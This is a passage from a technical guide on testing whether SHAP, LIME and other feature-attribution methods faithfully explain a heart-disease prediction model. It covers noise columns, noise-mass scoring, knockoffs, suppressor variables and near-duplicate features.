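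Thirteen noise columns, one for each real feature, are a natural start. Adding more makes the test harder and the comparisons finer, but also makes it more likely that some column correlates with the diagnosis by chance. With 208 training patients, the strongest of 13 noise columns will typically have a correlation of about 0.14 with the diagnosis, and the strongest of 130 about 0.20. Random forests have a further problem because each split is limited to a few randomly chosen columns. If 11 columns are drawn from 143 (roughly the square root, a common setting), all 11 will be noise about a third of the time, and the forest will have to split on one of them. Mikriukov and colleagues used between one and ten noise columns per real column for random forests, but stopped at three for logistic regression. For the heart table, 13, 39 and 130 noise columns would cover the same range.

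The original model accepts only 13 inputs, so the analyst has to train a new one to include the noise columns. The new model should have the same settings as the old one, and the analyst should compare their accuracy on the held-out patients. Even if the accuracy is similar, the test examines the explainer on a different model from the one the clinic uses. In *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025), SHAP's ranking of the original features moved further from the ranking without noise as the researchers added more noise features, although the effect depended on the size of the network. The analyst should therefore also compare the ranking of the 13 real features before and after adding the noise. If it changes a lot, a good score on the new model is little evidence about explanations of the old one.

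### Explaining the patients and repeating the test

All explainers should explain the same model's predictions for the same patients, and those that need background data should use the same data. Default settings can distort the comparison. LIME, for example, often reports only the most important features, and Mikriukov and colleagues set it to report ten in their main experiments. On a table with 26 columns, the analyst should set LIME to report all 26, because reporting ten would leave 16 without a score and make LIME appear to attribute less to noise than it does.

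An analyst cannot use noise columns to choose between the conditional and independent versions of SHAP. A noise column is unrelated to every other feature, so if the model doesn't use it, both versions should give it a value of zero.

The analyst then repeats the whole test with new random seeds, which change the split, the noise columns, the forest, and the altered patients that the explainer generates. The altered patients matter more than one might expect. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran several explainers 50 times on each of 50 patients from a heart-disease dataset, without changing the model. For each patient, they measured how far down the list the features' scores stayed clearly apart across the 50 runs. With a random forest, this reliable part of the list was at least as long for SHAP as for LIME in 74% of patients,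 and at least as long for LIME as for SHAP in 36% (ties count for both).

Conti and colleagues also tested an explainer that gives random scores. For 20% of the patients, the random explainer's reliable list was at least as long as LIME's. A noise column ranked fifth in one LIME explanation could easily be ranked ninth in the next. SHAP's scores overlapped most among the less important features, where noise columns should be, so the exact order of noise columns in a SHAP ranking also means little.

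Published tests tend to use few repeats. The study that overwrote columns used five for each noise feature, and the multi-omics study trained ten models at each noise level. On a table with 297 rows, twenty or more repeats would take little compute. The 89 patients in one run share the same forest and noise columns, so they don't count as 89 separate tests. The analyst should average over the patients within each run and then report the spread between runs.

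### Scoring the explanation

Noise mass is the share of the total absolute attribution that falls on the noise columns. If *N* is the set of noise columns and φ is the score of each column for one patient, then

$$\text{noise mass}=\frac{\sum_{j\in N}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{j}|\phi_j|},\qquad \text{signal mass}=1-\text{noise mass}$$

Mikriukov and colleagues used signal mass, and *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) uses a similar score, the share of attribution on any chosen group of features. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) ranks explainers by noise mass. The analyst has to take absolute values before averaging over patients. Otherwise a noise column that scores +0.02 for one patient and −0.02 for another averages to zero, which hides the error.

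A noise mass can't be interpreted without knowing the number of noise columns. An explainer that gave every column the same score would have a signal mass of 13/26 = 0.50 with 13 noise columns, and 13/143 = 0.09 with 130. A signal mass of 0.60 would therefore be barely better than chance in the first case and quite good in the second. At that signal mass, the average noise column gets two thirds as much attribution as the average real column when there are 13 noise columns, and one fifteenth as much when there are 130.

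| Noise columns | Signal mass if all columns score equally | Chance that a random ranking puts noise first | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.071 |
| 19 | 0.41 | 59% | 0.050 |
| 39 | 0.25 | 75% | 0.025 |
| 130 | 0.09 | 91% | 0.008 |
| 259 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.004 |

Noise mass has two weaknesses. First, explainers that concentrate their scores get a lower noise mass, whether or not they are more accurate. If a real feature scores 0.3 and a noise column 0.1, the noise mass is 0.25. Squaring both scores reduces it to 0.10, although the squared scores contain no new information about the model. Second, signal mass counts every real column as signal. An explainer that always assigned its entire score to fasting blood sugar would have a perfect signal mass of 1, even if the model hardly used blood sugar.

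The rank of the best noise column avoids the first weakness because it depends only on the order of the scores. It is also better for comparing LIME with SHAP, whose scores measure different things. The best noise column ranks 14th if all 13 real features score above it. Even a sound explainer may not achieve this, since some of the real features may be useless to the model. A noise column may then rank 12th without any fault in the explainer, but one in first place is much more worrying.

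Other researchers have used similar counts. The GraphSVX team counted the noise features among the top *k* and compared the explainers with one that picks features at random. For cases where the irrelevant features are known, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes two scores, which measure how often an irrelevant feature ranks first and how many irrelevant features rank above a relevant one.

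To judge a single real feature, the analyst can turn its position among *m* noise columns into a p-value:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of noise columns scoring at least as high as the feature}}{m+1}$$

If the feature were just another noise column, it would be equally likely to take any of the *m* + 1 places in the ranking, so it would come first with probability 1/(*m* + 1). This is the smallest possible p-value, so it takes 19 noise columns to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. The reasoning works only if the noise columns are like the feature in every other way, which for cholesterol means using 19 shuffled copies of the cholesterol column.

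Testing all 13 features requires a stricter threshold, because even if all of them were useless, an average of 0.65 would reach p = 0.05 by chance. The usual remedy is to divide the threshold by 13, but then no feature can pass without at least 259 noise columns. The table would have 272 columns and only 208 training patients, which would make it a strange basis for judging a heart-disease model. Choosing one or two features in advance, such as ST depression, and using the p-value only for them is more sensible.

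### Boruta and knockoffs

Comparing real columns with useless ones comes from feature selection, the task of choosing which columns to keep. In 2010 Miron Kursa and Witold Rudnicki published Boruta, a method that adds a shuffled copy of every column to the table and trains a random forest on all of them. A real column scores a hit if it is more important than every shuffled copy. Boruta repeats this with new shuffles, keeps the columns that score hits in significantly more than half of the runs, and rejects those that score hits in significantly fewer. With 20 runs, for example, a column needs at least 15 hits to be kept, before any correction for the number of columns.

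*Design and Development of an Efficient Explainable AI Framework* describes a heart-disease model by Manikandan and colleagues that used Boruta to choose features, and notes that this selection could make random forests perform worse.

Boruta assumes the importance scores are right and uses the shuffled copies to judge the features, whereas a test of an explainer uses the copies, which are assumed to be useless, to judge the scores. One run can't do both, because if the heart scan result scores no higher than its shuffled copies, the model may not need it or the explainer may have missed it, and the comparison can't show which.

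Shuffled copies are also a poor comparison for a feature that is irrelevant but correlated with a relevant one. Suppose age adds nothing to the prediction once the model has maximum heart rate. Older patients still tend to have lower maximum heart rates, so the forest can use age as a substitute when heart rate is not among the columns available at a split. A shuffled copy of age can't fill that role, because shuffling breaks its link to both heart rate and the diagnosis. Age will therefore score higher than its copies and get a low p-value. This shows that age is related to a relevant feature, but not that the model would predict less well without age.

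Knockoffs, which Rina Barber and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2015, deal with this problem. A knockoff of age is an artificial column with the same correlations to the other features as age itself, made without using the diagnosis. In the general version, exchanging age for its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged. If age adds nothing to the other features, age and its knockoff are therefore equally likely to get the higher score. For each feature one computes

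$$W_j=|\phi_j|-|\tilde\phi_j|$$

where the second term is the knockoff's score. For a useless feature, *W* is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative values gives an estimate of how many of the large positive ones are due to luck. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below *q*, one selects the features with *W* ≥ *t*, for the smallest *t* that satisfies

$$\frac{1+\#\{j:W_j\le -t\}}{\#\{j:W_j\ge t\}}\le q$$

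This is not very practical for 13 features. The numerator is at least 1, so with *q* at 10% the method must select at least ten features or none. The analyst also has to estimate how all 13 features depend on each other from a few hundred patients, and a poor estimate produces poor knockoffs. Knockoffs are a fairer comparison for correlated features but less useful for catching an explainer's mistakes. A forest can reasonably use the knockoff of age as a rough substitute for heart rate, and an explainer that reports this is correct.

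This is even more true of duplicates. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) reports that duplicating the top feature in the 303-patient heart table could push it down to second or third place. *MCIR* (2026) adds as many as 32 slightly noisy copies of one feature and measures how much the ranking of the original features changes. These copies contain nearly all the information in the original, so giving them credit is not a mistake. Such tests show how an explainer divides credit between columns that can replace each other. An explainer could pass every test with shuffled columns and still divide this credit badly, for example by moving credit from ST depression to ST slope.

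### Noise in the existing values

Some experiments add noise to the values already in the table, which answers a different question. In the main part of their study, Mikriukov and colleagues changed each value *x* to

$$\tilde x=x+\sigma\cdot\text{sd}\cdot\varepsilon$$

where sd is the feature's standard deviation and ε a random number from the standard bell curve. They then compared the SHAP rankings before and after with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the two rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. This measures stability. An explanation can be stable without being faithful, and a faithful one should change if the added noise moves a patient into a region where the model works differently.

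The rankings were least stable for samples with the most uncertain predictions. With random forests, leaving out the half of the samples with the more uncertain predictions raised the average τ from 0.74 to 0.78 for a table of wines, from 0.82 to 0.94 for one of dried beans, and from 0.88 to 0.97 for one of rice grains. These figures don't show which features the forests used.

In *Contextual Explanation Networks*, Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017) tested LIME on handwritten digits and film reviews. The model made its predictions from clean data, and LIME had to explain them using a second set of features, to which the researchers had added Gaussian noise. However much noise they added, LIME's linear models matched the predictions almost perfectly, even when the features were essentially pure noise. The researchers' own type of network, which has to make its predictions through the noisy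 features, performed worse as the noise increased.

This result is partly due to how LIME works. LIME fits a new linear model to each case, and the model's constant term could match a single prediction without using the features. The model being explained also never saw the noisy features, so no attribution to them could have been faithful. The experiment does show that a close match between LIME's linear model and the prediction is no evidence that the features in the explanation mean anything. It doesn't show how much credit LIME would give a useless column if the model also had 13 useful ones, which the test on the heart table would measure.

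### What noise columns have shown so far

*Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023) describes the smallest experiment, in which the researchers trained a random forest on three informative features and three random ones. They explained the forest with SHAP, LIME and their own method, CounterShapley. All three methods assigned more importance to the informative features, but none assigned zero to the random ones. SHAP and CounterShapley had assigned exactly zero to unused features in an earlier experiment, so the forest had probably learned to use the random features a little.

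LIME looks worse in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*. The researchers made 24 artificial datasets with two features each. In half, the outcome depended only on the first feature, so the second was useless unless it was correlated with the first. They also flipped none, a quarter or half of the outcomes, which they call "noise". LIME and another method that fits a simple local model gave the two features comparable importance, and the researchers advise against using either method on data with irrelevant variables.

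The explainers were clearly at fault on part of the data. When all outcomes were correct, the decision trees' internal scores gave all the weight to the first feature, so explainers that gave the second substantial credit were wrong. But when the researchers had flipped half of the outcomes, there was nothing left to learn, and some of the trees relied mostly on the second feature. The researchers' overall verdict on LIME combines these cases. Their datasets also have only one useful feature, while a patient in the heart table has up to 13 that can compete with the noise. The advice to avoid LIME seems premature for such a table, though it is a good reason to test LIME on it.

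*ChaosMining* (2024) is a larger benchmark. The researchers wrote formulas that compute an outcome from a few features and added 100 noise features. They trained neural networks on 8,000 of 10,000 artificial rows and repeated each experiment with five seeds. They scored each attribution method by the overlap between its top *k* features and the *k* features in the formula. If the formula had five features, a random ranking would score about 5%.

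Plain gradients, which measure how fast the prediction changes as each feature changes, did best, ahead of integrated gradients, DeepLift (which compares the activity inside the network with that for a baseline input) and feature ablation (which removes features and records the change). They were also the most consistent from one sample to the next and needed the least computation.

The scoring may have favoured plain gradients. Integrated gradients gives zero to any feature that equals its baseline value, and the benchmark would count this as a miss if the feature is in the formula. A plain gradient does not depend on the distance from the baseline, so it would avoid this penalty. Plain gradients are no better suited to a clinic's random forest than integrated gradients, though.

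The other main finding is probably more relevant to the heart table. All four methods did better when the network predicted better, which it did with more data and fewer noise features. A poor score for an explainer may be due to a poor model. The heart table has 208 training patients, while ChaosMining had 8,000 rows, so chance correlations are about six times as large in the heart table. An explainer could do well on ChaosMining and much worse on the heart table.

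The researchers also tested images, placing a small picture on either random pixels or a photograph of flowers. Most networks and attribution methods performed better with the flowers. Results for one kind of noise may therefore not hold for another, which is one more reason to use noise columns that resemble the real ones.

The published test closest to the design for the heart table is by Mikriukov and colleagues. They added Gaussian noise columns to real tables from the UCI repository, retrained random forests and logistic regressions, and explained held-out samples with SHAP. They wanted to test whether SHAP's explanations are worse where the model's predictions are more uncertain. They measured a forest's uncertainty by how much the predictions of its 100 trees differed, and compared 50 samples with low uncertainty, 50 with high uncertainty and 50 chosen at random.

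Samples with low uncertainty consistently had the highest signal mass. In samples with high uncertainty, attribution shifted substantially towards the noise columns, and random samples were in between. The researchers tested only SHAP this way, so the result does not show whether another explainer would have done better.

Some of the drift could arise because the noise mass is a share of the total attribution. When the trees disagree, the prediction is often near the middle, and the real features may have smaller attributions. Suppose SHAP gives the noise columns a total of 0.05 in each of two samples, but gives the real features 0.45 in the first and only 0.15 in the second. The noise mass is then 10% for the first and 25% for the second, although the noise columns received the same total. Reporting this total next to the noise mass would show whether the attribution on noise had grown.

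The result still matters in the clinic, because doctors are most likely to want an explanation when the model is unsure. An average over all 89 held-out patients could look good even if the explanations for the 30 most uncertain ones were full of noise, so the analyst should report those 30 separately. Mikriukov and colleagues call the explanations of uncertain samples unfaithful, but their noise test doesn't establish this, because the forests may really have used the noise columns for those samples.

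## Checking whether the model itself relies on the noise

An explainer that assigns importance to a noise column may be right. A model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training patients, and it may then raise or lower someone's predicted risk because of a random number. A faithful explanation must show this, but noise mass counts it as an error. The analyst therefore needs to find out how much the model relies on the noise before concluding that the explainer is wrong.

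### How a model comes to use random numbers

In a finite sample, a column unrelated to the diagnosis almost always has some correlation with it by chance. The standard error of that correlation is about 1/√*n*, or 0.057 for 303 patients. Training on all 303 patients instead of 208 would therefore lower the typical correlation of the strongest noise column only from 0.14 to 0.11 with 13 noise columns, and from 0.20 to 0.16 with 130. A correlation of 0.11 is roughly the threshold for a single column in the usual significance test, so about half of all sets of 13 noise columns contain at least one that passes.

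Decision trees make this worse because they keep dividing the patients into smaller groups. Suppose a branch has six patients left, three sick and three healthy. A column of random numbers has a 10% chance of separating them perfectly, because 2 of the 20 possible arrangements put all the sick patients on one side. With 13 such columns, the chance that at least one does so is 75%. A split on that column is perfect for these six patients but meaningless, so it changes predictions for new patients in a random direction.

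Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, studied a random forest's built-in importance score, which adds up how well the splits on each feature sort the training cases. They proved a bound on how much credit a noisy feature can be expected to get from a single tree, and showed that deep trees give such features more credit than shallow ones. They correct the score with out-of-bag samples, the cases that a given tree did not see in training. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) reports a similar bias in SHAP values, traces it to the inclusion of training cases, and suggests a remedy.

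*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes two later corrections. One shrinks SHAP values from training data when they disagree with those from other data, and the other uses out-of-bag samples. The paper adds a third, which replaces each score with a pessimistic lower estimate of its size. It reports that this reduces the importance of uninformative features with many distinct values.

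These corrections are useful for choosing which columns to collect. They can harm tests of faithfulness, because they judge a feature by whether it is informative about the outcome. If a forest's predicted risk for a patient depends on a random number, shrinking that number's score improves the noise mass but makes the explanation less accurate about the forest.

### A faithful explanation with a worse score

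In a constructed example, a linear model uses three real features and two noise columns, all standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. By chance, the model has learned a small weight on the first noise column. As with the clinic's formula, each feature's exact contribution is its weight times the patient's distance from the average. The table compares these contributions with the results of two imaginary explainers, one that reports zero for all noise and one that credits the wrong noise column.

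| Column | Weight | Patient's value | Exact contribution | Explainer that zeroes noise | Explainer that swaps noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST depression | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Age | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Maximum heart rate | −0.5 | 2.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Noise 1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise 2 | 0 | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| **Noise mass** | | | **5.5%** | **0%** | **5.5%** |

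The exact contributions have a noise mass of 0.15/2.75, or 5.5%. The explainer that zeroes the noise gets a perfect noise mass of 0 by leaving out the first noise column's contribution. That contribution matters for this patient because the real features put the model's score 0.20 below average, and the first noise column raises it to 0.05 below. The explainer that swaps the noise columns gets both of their contributions wrong but has the same noise mass as the exact answer.

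Noise mass also depends on what an explainer measures. If LIME reports the effect of a one-standard-deviation change, its correct scores have sizes 1.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, which give a noise mass of 3.8%. The correct noise mass for SHAP is 5.5%. Both explanations of the model would be correct, so the lower figure would not be a reason to prefer LIME.

### Measuring the model's reliance directly

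We can check whether the model relies on a noise column by changing the column's values at prediction time and seeing whether the model's output changes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use this approach to define the correct importance of each component, which is the model's output for the original input minus its output with that component altered. They use synthetic data because an altered real input may be unlike anything the model has seen. Noise columns avoid this problem even in a real table. A noise value is unrelated to anything else about the patient, so replacing it with another patient's value gives an equally likely input.

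For each noise column *j*, the analyst replaces the patient's value with the values of the other patients in turn and averages the results:

$$D_j(x)=f(x)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x\text{ with column }j\text{ taken from patient }k\bigr)$$

The total error on the noise columns is then

$$\sum_{j\in N}\bigl|\phi_j-D_j\bigr|$$

In the constructed example, *D* is 0.15 for the first noise column and 0 for the second, up to sampling error. The exact contributions have an error of 0, the explainer that zeroes the noise has an error of 0.15, and the one that swaps the columns has an error of 0.30, which is the correct ranking. For 89 held-out patients and 13 noise columns, the calculation takes about 100,000 predictions, which is little computation for a small forest.

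The analyst should record the change in the model's output rather than in its accuracy. For new patients, replacing one set of random numbers with another leaves the expected accuracy the same, so the permutation importance ratio will be about 1 even when the model relies heavily on the noise. For the training patients, the ratio will be above 1 because the model has fitted those particular numbers. The gap between the two ratios measures overfitting.

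The formula for *D* matches the Shapley value only when the model adds up separate effects. Suppose a tree uses a noise column only if ST depression is above 2 mm. For a patient at 1 mm, changing the noise does nothing, so *D* is zero. SHAP also accounts for cases where ST depression is treated as unknown, so it can correctly give the noise a small score. A small disagreement between SHAP and *D* therefore does not prove an error. But if no replacement changes the output for any patient, a substantial score on that column is hard to defend. LIME needs a different comparison because it estimates a slope. The analyst can move the noise value up and down by a standard deviation and measure the change in output per step.

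Another remedy is regularisation, which makes the model rely less on noise by penalising complicated models. The lasso, for example, sets small weights in a linear model to exactly zero, and a minimum group size can stop a forest from splitting small groups. A random column separates six sick from six healthy patients with probability 2/924, so with 13 such columns the chance that at least one splits them perfectly is about 3%, compared with 75% in the group of six. But if the clinic's own model has small groups, a test on the regularised model is weak evidence about explanations of the model in use.

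The analyst can also force the model to ignore the noise. In a linear model, this means fixing the noise weights at zero. For a forest, the analyst can wrap the clinic's original 13-column model in a short program that accepts 26 columns and discards the 13 noise columns. This leaves the clinic's model unchanged, and any importance the explainer assigns to the noise is the explainer's error.

Some of these mistakes will be tiny. LIME fits its linear model to a finite number of altered patients, so some correlations will arise by chance. With 5,000 equally weighted patients, these would have a standard error of about 0.014. Using more altered patients should shrink the resulting scores towards zero, so if they don't shrink, there is another problem.

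It makes sense to run the test on both the wrapped model and the retrained one. The wrapped model can expose an explainer that falsely reports reliance on noise, but an explainer that always ignores noise will pass. Comparing the scores to *D* on the retrained model can detect that explainer too.

### When an unused feature correlates with a used one

Real features are rarely independent, which makes the correct attribution harder to determine. Suppose a model's risk score equals *z*₁, the number of standard deviations by which a patient's maximum heart rate falls below the average. The model doesn't use *z*₂, the patient's age in standard deviations above the average, but *z*₁ and *z*₂ have a correlation of 0.8. If both values are 1 for a patient, the score is 1 above average. How much of that difference should be attributed to age?

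The conditional version of SHAP fills in unknown features with values typical of similar patients. If we know only that the age is 1, the expected heart-rate shortfall is 0.8 (assuming a linear relationship), and so is the expected score. The four values that SHAP needs are

$$v(\varnothing)=0,\quad v(\{z_1\})=1,\quad v(\{z_2\})=0.8,\quad v(\{z_1,z_2\})=1$$

Averaging over the two orders in which we could learn the features gives

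$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0.8)=0.6,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0.8-0)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0.4$$

The independent version, called interventional in the literature, ignores the correlation when it fills in the heart rate. Knowing the age then changes nothing, so *v*({*z*₂}) is 0 and the scores are 1 for heart rate and 0 for age. With a correlation of ρ, the conditional scores would be 1 − ρ/2 for heart rate and ρ/2 for age.

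Researchers have argued over these two answers for years, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises their positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum say that the conditional version confuses association with causation, and they recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for managing risk, because the interventional version evaluates the model on combinations of values that never occur and can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features.

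*True to the Model or True to the Data?* illustrates the choice with a health survey of 25,535 people. The researchers trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. Interventional SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero, while conditional SHAP gave it credit and lowered the scores of the other features. They note that conditional SHAP could therefore help expose a model that relies on a forbidden feature through its correlates. It could also mislead an auditor who only wanted to know which columns the model reads.

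Their second example concerns loans. They ranked each applicant's features using each version of SHAP, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one after another. The predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was inevitable because, for a linear model, the interventional score is the change from setting a feature to its average. The experiment therefore illustrates what the score means but is not independent evidence for it.

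In the third example, which aimed to find genes, the researchers simulated patients' response to a drug as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a lasso. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because the lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and conditional SHAP gives the dropped ones some credit. The researchers could get a similar effect without changing the explainer by switching to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features.

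For testing faithfulness, the interventional answer of 1 and 0 seems better, since the model would give the same score to a patient of any age with this heart rate. The conditional version also requires the analyst to model how the features depend on each other, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) points out is difficult. A table of 13 features has 8,190 subsets that leave some features known and others unknown, and the heart table has only a few hundred patients from which to learn all these relationships. But the objection about impossible patients is valid. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) accepts it and proposes a decomposition that combines the two versions, so that users can see both the effect of the model and the effect of dependence between features.

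*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third answer, which depends on why the features correlate. If age lowers the heart rate, making the patient older would raise the risk score, and the causal scores are 0.6 and 0.4, as in the conditional version. If a third factor causes both, changing the age alone would not affect the heart rate, and the scores are 1 and 0. Correlations alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases.

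Noise columns can't settle the dispute, even if the model uses them, because a random number is unrelated to the patient's other values. The analyst can find out which version a piece of software computes by adding a column that correlates with heart rate at 0.8 and making the wrapped model ignore it. A score near zero for that column indicates the interventional version. The analyst still has to decide whether that version suits the purpose.

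In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) found 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, and 42% of them drew conclusions about the data rather than the model. The researchers then tested such conclusions on simulated data in which the true effects were linear. The explanations typically failed to match the true effects and often got the sign wrong, even when the features were independent and the model predicted well.

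The constructed patient shows one reason. Age has a weight of +0.8 but a SHAP score of −0.4, because the patient is younger than average. A reader who took the sign as the effect of age would wrongly conclude that getting older lowers the risk. Dividing the score by the patient's distance from the average, −0.5, recovers the weight, and Ragodos and colleagues recommend this correction. The negative sign is correct, so a test that marked it as an error would be judging SHAP by something it doesn't measure.

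### Suppressor variables

A feature that can't predict the outcome by itself can still be essential to an accurate model. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give the example of a disease that raises blood pressure and has nothing to do with age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model should adjust the blood pressure reading for the patient's age. Age is then a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to remove a disturbance from another feature.

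The simplest version comes from Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*:

$$x_1=\text{signal}+\text{disturbance},\qquad x_2=\text{disturbance},\qquad \hat y=x_1-x_2=\text{signal}$$

The signal is +1 for the sick and −1 for the healthy. The weights are 1 and −1, so someone reading them would think the two features are equally important, although *x*₂ has no relation to the diagnosis.

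Suppose that the disturbance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that a sick patient has a disturbance of −0.8. Then *x*₁ is 0.2, *x*₂ is −0.8, and the model correctly outputs 1. Interventional SHAP gives 0.2 to *x*₁ and 0.8 to the suppressor, *x*₂. Conditional SHAP also gives the suppressor credit, with scores of about 0.6 for *x*₁ and 0.4 for *x*₂, because the expected signal given *x*₁ alone is only about 0.2, and learning *x*₂ afterwards adds 0.8.

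Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a more general case where the disturbances in the two features have correlation *c* and standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂. The best linear model gives the suppressor a weight of −*c s*₁/*s*₂ times the weight of the informative feature. If *c* is 0.9 and *s*₁ is twice *s*₂, the suppressor's weight is 1.8 times as large in magnitude as the informative feature's. Permutation importance also assigns importance to the suppressor whenever *c* is not zero, though less than to the informative feature.

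Removal tests don't help, because the model does need the suppressor. In the example with a standard deviation of 1, the model is always right when it has both features. Its accuracy falls to 84% if the analyst sets *x*₂ to its average of zero, and to 76% if the analyst shuffles *x*₂. An explainer that ranks the suppressor highly will therefore look faithful in a removal test. Haufe and colleagues regard this as a flaw that the tests share with the explainers.

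They propose a stricter requirement, the statistical association property, under which an explainer may call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and permutation importance all fail to meet this requirement. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) applied a similar criterion to a benchmark with linear data and found that many popular methods performed poorly.

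This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses attributions to discover causes of disease or to choose treatments. Haufe and colleagues also warn auditors that a high score for sex or race may mean that the model is removing that attribute's influence from other features. The criticism is less convincing when applied to faithfulness. The patient's blood pressure of 0.2 is ordinary in general but high for someone so young, and a doctor would probably want to know both facts. An explanation that left out age would make the prediction look strange.

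Part of the disagreement is about what it means to change a feature. If the patient grew older, normal blood pressure would rise too, and the two changes would cancel, leaving the prediction the same. If a clerk typed in the wrong age, the prediction would change. Haufe and colleagues have the first kind of change in mind when they question whether the model "uses" the suppressor at all, while interventional SHAP describes the second.

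Explainers can meet the stricter requirement in some cases. The pattern method, which Haufe and others introduced in 2014, replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the simple example the output equals the signal, which has no covariance with the disturbance, so the suppressor scores exactly zero. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extended this to single predictions. Their method, PatternLocal, first runs an explainer such as LIME, then measures how each feature varies with the output of LIME's linear model among cases similar to the one in question:

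$$a_j=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(x_j,\,w^\top x)}{\operatorname{Var}(w^\top x)}$$

Here *w* contains LIME's coefficients. The researchers tested PatternLocal on a problem in which the outcome depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. A disturbance affects the measurements of both signals, and a third column records only the disturbance. On 2,500 samples, LIME, a version of SHAP and plain gradients all gave the third column substantial importance, while PatternLocal gave it almost none.

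Gjølbye and colleagues say that their method remains faithful to the model because it starts from LIME's approximation, but this is true only in a loose sense. In the simple example, changing *x*₂ alone moves the output as much as making the same change to *x*₁, and a score of zero for *x*₂ hides this.

Suppressors also limit which columns can serve as noise. A real column chosen because it has no correlation with the diagnosis may be a suppressor. Even random numbers become a suppressor if an analyst adds one to each patient's ST depression and includes the same numbers as a separate column. That column has no relation to the diagnosis, yet an accurate model will subtract it. Every explainer that reported the subtraction would then score worse on noise mass. Shuffled copies are safe because they are unrelated to both the diagnosis and the other features.

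### Near-duplicate features

*MCIR* includes a stress test for near-duplicate features, using 4,000 simulated records of household electricity use. The formula for consumption has four drivers, and the basic load has the largest coefficient. The researchers added 5, 10, 20 or 40 copies of the basic load, each with a little random noise, and checked whether the ranking of the four original drivers stayed the same.

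They compared their own score, MCIR, with two others. MCIR measures how much a feature reveals about the model's output beyond what a few closely related features already reveal. Marginal mutual information looks at each feature by itself, and PCIR is an earlier score from the same line of work. Four drivers make six pairs, so one can convert the reported rank correlations into the average number of pairs that changed order:

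| Copies added | MCIR | Mutual information | PCIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 3 |
| 40 | 1.6 | 4 | 3 |

MCIR kept the order best once there were ten or more copies. The result for mutual information is odd, because mutual information depends only on one feature and the model's output, so adding other columns cannot change it unless the output changes too. Some of the changes in order may therefore come from the model or from estimation errors, and the experiment doesn't separate these from the behaviour of the scores.

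A changed ranking can also be correct, because a forest retrained with 40 copies of a column may rely on each of the 41 nearly identical columns only about 1/41 as much as it relied on the original.

A second experiment on the same kind of data shows that independent noise reveals little about this problem. The dataset contained the four drivers, correlated stand-ins for them, and unrelated noise. LOCO retrains the model without a feature and measures the loss in accuracy. Shapley effects divide the variance of the model's output among the features and account for correlations between them. The last column is the credit left after subtracting the shares of the drivers and stand-ins.

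| Method | Four drivers | Stand-ins | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCIR | 98.3% | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| LOCO | 98.4% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Shapley effects | 33.1% | 66.1% | 0.8% |

All three methods would pass a noise test with almost the same score, although one gave two thirds of the credit to stand-ins and the others gave them about 1%. A removal test wouldn't have revealed the difference either. When the researchers replaced features with their averages in rank order, the model's accuracy fell about as fast with the Shapley effects ranking as with MCIR's, and faster than with LOCO's.

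Because MCIR gives stand-ins low scores, it can drop the most important feature from an explanation. If a table contains two exact copies of that feature, neither copy adds anything to the other, so both can score zero. The researchers acknowledge that statistical dependence alone can't show which of two exact copies is the original.

Changing one copy but not the other to see which one the model uses creates patients with a maximum heart rate of 171 in one column and 71 in its duplicate. The model's output for these patients may be a poor guide to its output for real ones, so this method doesn't give the clean measurement that it gives for noise columns.

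An analyst can instead score related features as a group. In the example with heart rate and age, the two scores add up to 1 under both versions of SHAP, and so do the scores of the signal and its suppressor. An analyst could group ST depression with ST slope, report their combined score, and change both together when measuring how much the model depends on them. The two versions of SHAP agree on a group's total only if the group is roughly independent of the other columns, and the total doesn't show which member the model used.

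## Planting a feature the model has to use

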